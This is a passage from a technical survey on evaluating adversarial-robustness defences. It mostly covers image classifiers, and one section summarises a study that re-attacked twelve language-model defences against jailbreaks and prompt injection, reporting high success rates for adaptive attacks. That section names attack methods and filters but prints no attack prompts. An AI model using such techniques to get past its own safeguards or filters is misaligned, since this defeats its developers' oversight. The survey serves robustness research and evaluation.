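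| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | A very long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budget was 8 for most of these defences and about 4 for cascade adversarial training. The attacks on the input transformations and Defense-GAN limited the total squared change instead of the change per pixel. Several designers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone.

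Athalye and colleagues could not lower the designers' own figures for the last two defences. This means little for cascade adversarial training, whose claim was modest, since standard adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same budget. The 47% for adversarial training is more interesting, but it is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. It shows that several competent gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to roughly the same level.

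### Agreement with the SPSA results

Three of these defences also appear in the study by Uesato and colleagues:

| Defence | Athalye and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 9% | About 10% |
| Input transformations | 0% | 0% (JPEG compression only) |
| Random resizing and padding | 0% | About 1% |

The protocols differ more than the figures. For PixelDefend the budgets were nearly identical, but Athalye and colleagues used a differentiable stand-in and Uesato and colleagues used SPSA. Both teams attacked their own implementations of the purifier, not the original. Athalye and colleagues built theirs on PixelCNN++, a later version of the network, and Uesato and colleagues used a faster reimplementation. The 10% that Uesato and colleagues reported has a margin of error of six points, so it is partly luck that it falls so close to the 9% from Athalye and colleagues.

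For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues allowed changes of 8, while Uesato and colleagues allowed only 2. The larger budget makes the attack easier, but Athalye and colleagues also had a harder goal. The model had to output a particular wrong class, chosen at random, and they counted a success only if the image fooled it ten times out of ten.

The two studies measured the size of a change differently for the input transformations. Athalye and colleagues also attacked two transformations that the other study did not, total variance minimisation and image quilting. They did this by combining the stand-in with averaging, and reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the transformations.

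Agreement between the two studies makes their results more credible, because teams with separate code are unlikely to make the same mistake. Anyone with the model and an altered image can check that a single attack succeeded, but readers of a paper see only a percentage, which could be wrong if a bug let the attack exceed its budget or the team rebuilt the defence badly. The methods also have different weaknesses. Replacing a step of the defence with a stand-in fails when the two are too different, and SPSA fails when it takes too few samples. This argument is strongest for PixelDefend and JPEG compression. Both teams attacked random resizing by averaging gradients, so there the agreement mostly helps rule out programming errors.

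Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend combined with adversarial training, for which Song and colleagues had claimed 70%, and found it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

### Defense-GAN, the partial case

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, the defence searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to that image, then classifies G(z) instead. Much like PixelDefend, it replaces a suspicious image with the nearest natural-looking one.

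A change of variable fits this defence well. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's input, z, and found generated pictures that were close to the original digit but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such a picture unchanged and misclassify it, so the principle behind the defence gives 0% robust accuracy. But the real defence finds z by gradient descent and often misses the closest picture. It turned the adversarial images into different pictures, many of which the classifier got right. Athalye and colleagues then used a stand-in gradient, which succeeded on 45% of images and left the 55% accuracy shown in the table.

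The remaining robustness therefore came from the imprecision of the defence's own search. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes an attack that searches over pairs of generated images and fully circumvents Defense-GAN, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also reports. Reading the 55% as partial robustness would have been wrong, even though a strong team had tried two approaches and published the result as an attack.

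### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

After 2018 most designers accepted that they should attack their own defences using full knowledge of how those defences work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were evaluated this way in 2017, one third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They re-attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

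These five results are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 except for the diverse ensemble, where it was about 2.5:

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains with a different loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
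| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Trains several networks to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |

k-Winners Take All was designed to break the gradient. A tiny change to the image changes which signals survive, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, much as the rounded score does. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients from 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself. The attack used in training had failed to find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

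The network underneath mixup inference already kept 42.5% accuracy without the defence, which makes this result look the least damaging. The defence's claimed gain was about 15 points, and the new attack reduced it to 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues used only 50 steps because the defence is slow to run, and they expected more computation to lower the figure further. Their attack did not try to refute the network's own 42.5%.

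Most of the drop in the diverse ensemble's accuracy came from running the attack properly. The designers had used ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from three random starts lowered it to 7%. A second attack of a different type eliminated the remaining accuracy.

One of the thirteen was a detector called The Odds are Odd. Its designers had noticed that adversarial images react more strongly to random noise than ordinary ones, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues observed that PGD produces images on which the classifier is unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images unusually close to the boundary between two classes. Either oddity is enough for the detector. So they picked an ordinary image xₜ from another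 class and looked for a small change that would reproduce its logits z(xₜ):

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

When this attack also averaged over the noise, it always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images. As with the PixelCNN detector, the designers had mistaken a property of existing attacks for a property of adversarial examples in general.

The robust sparse Fourier transform is another defence whose designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels in any way. This was implausible even before anyone attacked the defence, because changing 25 pixels is enough to alter which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the whole system and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for the same attack on an undefended network.

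Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques in their attacks on the thirteen defences. In their view, the designers' own adaptive attacks had failed for mundane reasons: they ran for too few steps, reused an attack meant for an earlier defence, or maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the input closer to being misclassified. They also concluded that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and that adapting attacks to a defence cannot be automated.

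All but one of the defence teams replied and accepted that the attacks worked, which makes the individual results unusually reliable. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas and took only one of each kind. Breaking all thirteen therefore doesn't show that at least 79% of such defences were breakable, as it would imply in a random sample. They did report every defence they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that they failed to break. They also say that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit, and that they refuted the evidence for those ideas.

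### Diffusion-based purification

The idea behind PixelDefend returned with better generative models. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, uses one to clean images. It first adds noise to the input x:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The added noise is supposed to drown the attacker's changes and leave enough of the picture to recover. A related defence, GDMP, also steers each step back towards the input.

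Attacking such a system with PGD requires the gradient of the whole computation. The usual way to compute it stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes more memory than most machines have. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps, and that the process is highly random. Evaluators therefore used shortcuts, such as the identity stand-in from 2018. The designers of DiffPure used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This needs little memory but depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

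Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tried a different shortcut. They removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that the shorter computation fitted in memory, and differentiated that directly. The attack used these approximate gradients, but they tested its images on the real defence. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8:

| Defence | Gradient in the earlier attack | Accuracy under it | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack |
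|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Stand-in | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, an earlier relative | Stand-in | 66.91% | 33.48% |

The approximation that had defeated PixelDefend made later defences look more robust than they were, because it assumes that cleaning an image barely changes it. That assumption is poor for a defence that adds a lot of noise and then removes it. Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under the standard suite AutoAttack, almost 17 points more than under PGD with averaging.

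### Errors in exact gradients

A program can in theory compute the exact gradient without running out of memory by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing everything else during the backward pass. Several teams had implemented this, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined their code and found faults in all of it. Some implementations averaged over too few random draws. Several probably rounded the time steps differently on the forward and backward passes, so the backward pass differentiated a slightly different computation from the one that had run. None handled GDMP's steering correctly, so their gradients omitted one of the routes by which the input affects the output.

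With these faults corrected, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier exact-gradient study, and GDMP's fell from 24.53% to 19.53%. These figures use the usual test, which purifies the final image once and checks the label. For DiffPure, the corrected exact gradients are only about as effective as Lee and Kim's approximation, which had already lowered accuracy to 46.84% in a somewhat different set-up.

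The larger drop came from changing the test. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so one purification of an adversarial image may succeed by luck. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had pointed out that an attacker can simply submit the same image again. They proposed to purify it several times and count the attack as successful if any copy fools the classifier. Kassis and colleagues used this rule with ten copies, and added a second one in which the defence takes a majority vote over the ten. They tested 256 CIFAR-10 images, with these accuracies:

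| Rule and gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| All ten copies right, stand-in gradient | 32.81% | 27.73% |
| All ten copies right, earlier "exact" gradient | 36.91% | 31.05% |
| All ten copies right, corrected gradient | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Majority right, stand-in gradient | 72.27% | 53.52% |
| Majority right, corrected gradient | 39.45% | 16.8% |

On both defences the faulty exact gradient did no better than the crude stand-in.

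The rule that all ten copies must be right is harsh. Kassis and colleagues applied it at every step of a 100-step attack, so an image could be purified 1,000 times, and some of the failures may be due to chance, as with any randomised classifier. Tramèr and colleagues had found an extreme case, a generative classifier that mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time on repeated tries. Whether the rule is fair depends on whether a real attacker can retry. Chance failures affect the majority vote less, and DiffPure keeps 39.45% accuracy under it, with a margin of error of about six points.

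The two teams disagree about why attacks struggle. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all the random draws misleads the attack, so they concentrate on the draws where the defence is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this unnecessary, because the purifier is itself a neural network and an attack can steer it. When they re-ran the *DiffHammer* attack with corrected gradients, it did about as well as the plain attack against majority-vote DiffPure and clearly worse against majority-vote GDMP. But under the harsh rule, it left DiffPure with 10.16% accuracy, compared with 17.19% for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to random variation, but chance alone would not often produce a gap of 18 images out of 256, so the question seems open for DiffPure.

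The most extreme example is a defence called MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process. The steering is a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which the usual software leaves out by default. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing term and measured 2.73% when all 128 copies had to be right and 25.78% under a majority vote. The original attack had almost no information about how the input affected the output, and PGD has the same problem with the rounded score.

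Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced majority-vote DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%. That attack replaces the pixel budget with a limit on perceptual difference, so it searches a different set of images. The 3% therefore does not lower the 39.45% measured under the pixel budget.

### Purifiers since 2025

The same mistake still turns up. *TARO* (2026) re-examines CLIPure, which cleans each image by running an optimisation at test time, and attributes its apparent robustness to an attack that could not account for how the cleaning changes with the input. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% for a new purifier under an attack with stand-in gradients, against 39.16% for the previous best. GDMP scored 75.59% under that type of attack before Lee and Kim reduced it to 24.06%, so the 69.08% is weak evidence until the new purifier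 has also withstood an attack that uses full gradients.

Other recent papers test defences more carefully. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests its purifier with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers for AI agents that view web pages as images, differentiates through the entire defence and then checks the attack by running it for longer. This lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second purifier was too short.

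A further check in that paper raised the budget to 128/255, which is enough for an attacker to erase the page by turning every pixel the same grey. The two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%, so either guessing does that well on these tasks or the attack is still weaker than it could be. These figures are rough because the check used only ten pages.

Re-attacking one purifier may also reveal weaknesses in others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a single diffusion purifier with PGD and averaging, then tried the resulting images on other purifiers without adjusting them. At a budget of 4, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which makes transfer easier than between unrelated systems. Still, the result is evidence against the robustness of new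 purifiers in this family.

Weak attacks have also overstated defences in privacy research. A model inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct recognisable faces from a network trained to identify people. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the loss and step size of a standard attack. Against a defence called NegLS, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against an undefended network, it rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. Under the stronger attack, the defence still reduced leakage, but by 28 percentage points instead of 72.

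### Language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against the two main threats to language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

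The definitions used for images do not fully apply to text. Researchers agree on which changes to an image an attack may search, for example every change of up to 8 levels per pixel value, but they have no equivalent for text. An attacker can usually write anything, so there is no limit ε to hold fixed when comparing two defences, and the success rate depends heavily on how long the attacker was allowed to search.

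Searching for a successful attack is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so a gradient helps predict how a model will respond to nearby images. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, and replacing one can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Attacks can compute gradients for the numbers that represent each fragment inside the model, but they must then switch to an actual fragment, where the gradient may no longer be accurate. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on text directly.

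Finally, someone has to decide whether a model's answer is harmful, whereas a test image comes with a correct label. Researchers often use another model as the judge, but it can make mistakes and an attack can fool it. An attack on an image classifier can only underestimate the true risk, but a judge that counts harmless answers as successes can push the estimate too high. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. Some tests avoid the problem, for example by checking only whether the model printed a fixed phrase.

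Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and people. For each defence they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work and put no tight limit on computation. The automated attacks had these success rates:

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the automated attack |
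|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |
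| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed tests gave much lower success rates. A standard set of prewritten attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Prewritten attacks resemble transfer attacks on an image classifier, because they were made for other models and cannot adapt to the defence being tested.

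These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each paper's own test where they could, so the tasks differ. The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of its own. In the tests of filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence scores, which the operator of a real service might withhold. The twelve defences were chosen to cover a range of techniques, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

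Human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and they found successful attacks in every scenario. On a subset where both were tried, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, 100%. The comparison slightly favours the humans, since it pools the best efforts of hundreds of people against one program. Even so, PIGuard's 71% should not be read as partial robustness, because the search that produced it missed attacks that people found in that subset.

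## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the attack

A re-attack on a published defence usually changes several things at once, and the attackers sometimes have to rebuild the defence before they can test it. A more controlled experiment is to attack one trained network with different settings and compare the accuracies. The network's adversarial risk is the same in every run, so any fall in accuracy is due to the network's obscurity to the earlier settings, which missed adversarial examples that were already there.

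### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed an addition to adversarial training. Logit pairing pushes the logits for an image and its adversarial version towards each other, by minimising

J + λ · average over i of D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

Here J is the adversarial training loss, f(xᵢ) is the logits for a training image, f(x̃ᵢ) is the logits for its adversarial version, D measures how much the two sets of logits differ, and λ is a weight.

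On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for their defence, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. These figures are for targeted attacks, which try to make the network output one particular wrong class. The attacks took at most 10 steps, each changing a pixel value by at most 2 levels. Moving a pixel value from its original level to the edge of the budget takes at least eight of these steps, so the attacks had little opportunity to change direction.

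Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of the default 20 lowered its accuracy sharply, though they give no figure. They then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network output the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network also scored roughly 0% at this budget, though the attack needed fewer steps on it.

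Kannan and colleagues accepted this result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% and the 0.6% therefore come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure obscurity. The comparison of 20 and 100 steps does keep the network fixed.

### Steps, step size and restarts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) reported the missing numbers in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked another network that Kannan and colleagues had released, for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also trained networks with two other methods from Kannan and colleagues' paper, which take less computation because they don't need adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing pushes together the logits of two randomly chosen training images, and logit squeezing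 penalises large logits.

They ran PGD on 1,000 images per dataset with three groups of settings:

| Network | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | The same, with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
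| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit pairing network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

On MNIST, the budget was 76.5 levels. The default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels, and the second took 200 steps of 50. The third repeated the second from 10,000 random starting points and kept the worst result for each image. On the other two datasets, the budget was 16 levels. The default attack took 10 steps of 2, the second took 400 steps of 4, and the third repeated the second with 100 restarts.

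Evaluating with the weak attack overstates the defences' accuracy and also ranks them in the wrong order. On Tiny ImageNet, the logit pairing network is 6 points more accurate than adversarial training under default PGD, but almost 13 points less accurate under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing is likewise more accurate than adversarial training under default PGD and less accurate under the strongest attack.

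Step size and number of steps change together between the first two columns, so the table can't separate their effects. Only the number of restarts changes between the last two columns. On MNIST, the added restarts lower accuracy under attack by 34 points for logit squeezing, compared with under 5 for adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss in random directions around test images and found that the logit methods can create many small local maxima, where a search that starts in the wrong place stops. If each start has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on some image, a single start will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 will succeed with a probability of 99.995%.

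Even the strongest of these attacks may not show whether a model is robust. On MNIST, a model trained with adversarial logit pairing but without adversarial training still had 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether logit pairing had made models more robust or had distorted the loss too much for their attack to work. A success rate that stops rising as steps are added is not conclusive either. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check that the success rate stays the same, but they also cite a case in which gradient descent needed a million steps.

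Tuning these settings by hand for every defence is slow and easy to get wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point it has found.

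Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 networks, giving each the same number of steps. With cross-entropy as the loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful ordinary version and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the margin loss, it was 50.42% and 49.46%. On average, the better step rule lowered accuracy by about one point, and the better loss lowered it by more than four.

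### Why cross-entropy can fail

The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇z_i

where z_i is the logit for class i, p_i its probability and y the true class. When the network is very confident in the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and both terms almost vanish. A small slope does not by itself stop PGD, which uses only the sign of each slope. The trouble starts when the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero, because zero has no sign and the pixel stays where it is.

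In 32-bit floating point, this happens in two stages. Once the true class leads by about 17 logits, p_y rounds to 1 and the first term becomes zero. The attack can still use the second term, which raises the logits of the wrong classes. Once the lead passes about 103, the other probabilities fall below the smallest positive number the format can hold, roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and the whole gradient becomes zero.

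Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can therefore hide adversarial examples without changing any decision. The cat picture from the first section had logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for frog. Multiplying these by 100 keeps the answer as cat but raises its lead over dog from 2 to 200. The computer then rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1 and the others to exactly 0, so PGD returns the picture unchanged. Dividing the logits by 100 makes the attack work again.

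Networks can reach this state even when nobody intended a defence, because training on cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct class's score further above the others. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For an ordinary ResNet-20, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested, 500 filled and 500 empty. For a smaller network, it was zero on all the filled bubbles but on none of the empty ones. The smaller network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ on the empty bubbles, which a 32-bit floating-point number can still represent.

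Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

In their main tests, this network had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%. The second attack also had the advantage of aiming at nine wrong classes in turn, but an untargeted version with the same loss still reduced accuracy to 44.50%, so most of the gap comes from the loss. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so the cross-entropy attack had not misled them.

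Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, later changed only the loss, running 100 steps of PGD on the same network with identical step sizes. The network kept 79.12% accuracy under cross-entropy and 40.07% under the margin loss. When they divided the logits by the gap between the two largest before applying cross-entropy, accuracy was 40.15%. Cross-entropy therefore works about as well as the margin loss on this network once the logits are rescaled.

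The network of Atzmon and colleagues is an extreme case. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested with the usual pixel budget, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed accuracy by less than 3 points, and on three of them the margin loss was slightly weaker. Rescaled cross-entropy was stronger than the ordinary version on all 15 networks. Yu and colleagues attribute this improvement to rounding errors in the ordinary version. This is less convincing for the small gains, because adversarially trained networks are usually not confident enough for their gradients to round to zero. Rescaling also changes how much weight cross-entropy gives to the runner-up class, which could help an attack even without rounding errors.

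### A loss that ignores scale

A classifier's decision depends only on the order of its logits, so it stays the same if we add a constant to every logit or multiply them all by a positive constant. Ideally, the attack's loss would stay the same too. Cross-entropy doesn't change when we add a constant, but it does when we multiply. The same is true of the margin loss, since multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the margin by 100, but this does much less harm than the change in cross-entropy.

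Croce and Hein start from the margin and divide it by another difference between logits. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a constant multiplier cancels between top and bottom. The obvious divisor is the gap between the two highest logits, but when the network is right, this gap equals the margin. The ratio would then always be 1 and have no slope. They therefore use the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

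DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. The attack tries to raise the DLR, which is between −1 and 0 when the network is right and positive when it is wrong. For the cat picture it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4, and multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The formula needs at least three classes, so the study of the two-class ballot networks uses a modified version.

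The scale-free loss can stop being useful when a model's scores are nearly equal, because its divisor becomes extremely small. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a detector whose scores behave this way on inputs unlike its training data. Auto-PGD left 20% accuracy with the scale-free loss and 2% with cross-entropy. The order was reversed on a network trained with defensive distillation, which inflates the logits, with 99% accuracy under cross-entropy and 0% under the scale-free loss. An evaluator who doesn't know which way a new defence will fail should therefore try both losses.

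### Warning signs

An evaluator can often tell that an attack has failed without having a better one. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a weaker attack with a stronger one in several ways. The stronger attack has every option the weaker one has, so if it does worse, its search must have failed.

An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step. If it doesn't, the step size may be too large or the code may contain an error. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying smaller steps if it doesn't mostly rise. These mistakes can also occur when attacking an ordinary network, so a many-step attack that does no better suggests a problem with the attack and is not evidence that the defence masks its gradients.

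White-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, reduced accuracy to 47.99%, while the white-box cross-entropy attack reduced it only to 79.67%. Comparing the two would have shown that the cross-entropy attack was too weak. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks on each image, because a white-box attack can do better on average and still miss images that the black-box attack fools.

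Finding the expected order is much weaker evidence. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA on their logit squeezing network for MNIST, which left 54.1% accuracy. Default PGD had left 70.6%, so the warning sign was present. PGD with more and larger steps left 39.0%, so the sign disappeared, even though restarts would lower the accuracy by another 34 points.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a new randomised defence kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under a suite of white-box attacks. The paper treats the lower white-box accuracy as a sign that the gradients are informative. But Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised models, so Square Attack would probably have done worse even if the gradients were uninformative. The paper also presents it as reassuring that accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more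 steps, up to 100. Carlini and colleagues would instead conclude that the attack needs more steps, since the curve has not levelled off.

Accuracy should never rise with the budget, since a larger budget only gives the attacker more options. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports results that break this rule for one of its networks. If accuracy stops falling as the budget grows, the steps may be too small to use the larger budget. Starting from the original image, 20 steps of half a level can move a pixel value by at most 10 levels, so raising the budget from 10 to 16 would make no difference.

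With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy stays high, the attack is failing. However, we can't infer from failure at a huge budget how much the attack misses at a small one.

Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited attacks on six recent robust models, using ten images for each, and called all six evaluations unreliable because some attacks failed. On Carmon and colleagues' network, the cross-entropy attack failed on four images, yet Croce and Hein's targeted attack lowered the network's accuracy at the usual budget by only about 2 points, from 61.74% to 59.54%. On Ding and colleagues' network, the unlimited attack failed on two images, but the targeted attack lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, from 50.12% to 41.74%. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison, but the number of failures was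 a poor guide to how much accuracy had been overstated.

Random search is the crudest check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools a network that has withstood PGD, PGD missed an adversarial example. The main exception is a randomised classifier, which can err by chance. When random search finds nothing, we learn very little, as the linear score in the second section showed.

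These checks perform unevenly on the rounded linear score, which has 60 hidden failures in 100 images. PGD started from the original image leaves 95% accuracy whether it takes one step or many, so comparing the two reveals no problem. Random search would catch about four of the 60 vulnerable images if their scores were evenly spread, which is enough to reveal a problem but not its size. PGD still leaves 95% accuracy even with an unlimited budget, and SPSA does far better than PGD, so these two checks would leave little doubt that PGD overstates the model's robustness.

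Carlini and colleagues expect that some useless defences would pass every item on their checklist, and they note that some of the strongest defences fail a few.

### Planted adversarial examples

In a normal evaluation nobody knows how many adversarial examples an attack ought to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid this problem by altering the network so that the right answer is known. For each test image:

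1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly at its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if it cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try about as many random points as the attack uses queries, because a test that random guessing can pass can't show whether the attack is good.

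They applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Nobody had previously broken two of those 11 defences. For one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because a programming error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Once the error was fixed and the attack ran for 75 steps instead of 20, it passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

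The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Detectors need two tests, because an attack that ignores the detector might still find a planted example that the detector happens to accept. In the second test, the attack has to find planted examples that the detector rejects. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and lowered the defence's accuracy below 12%.

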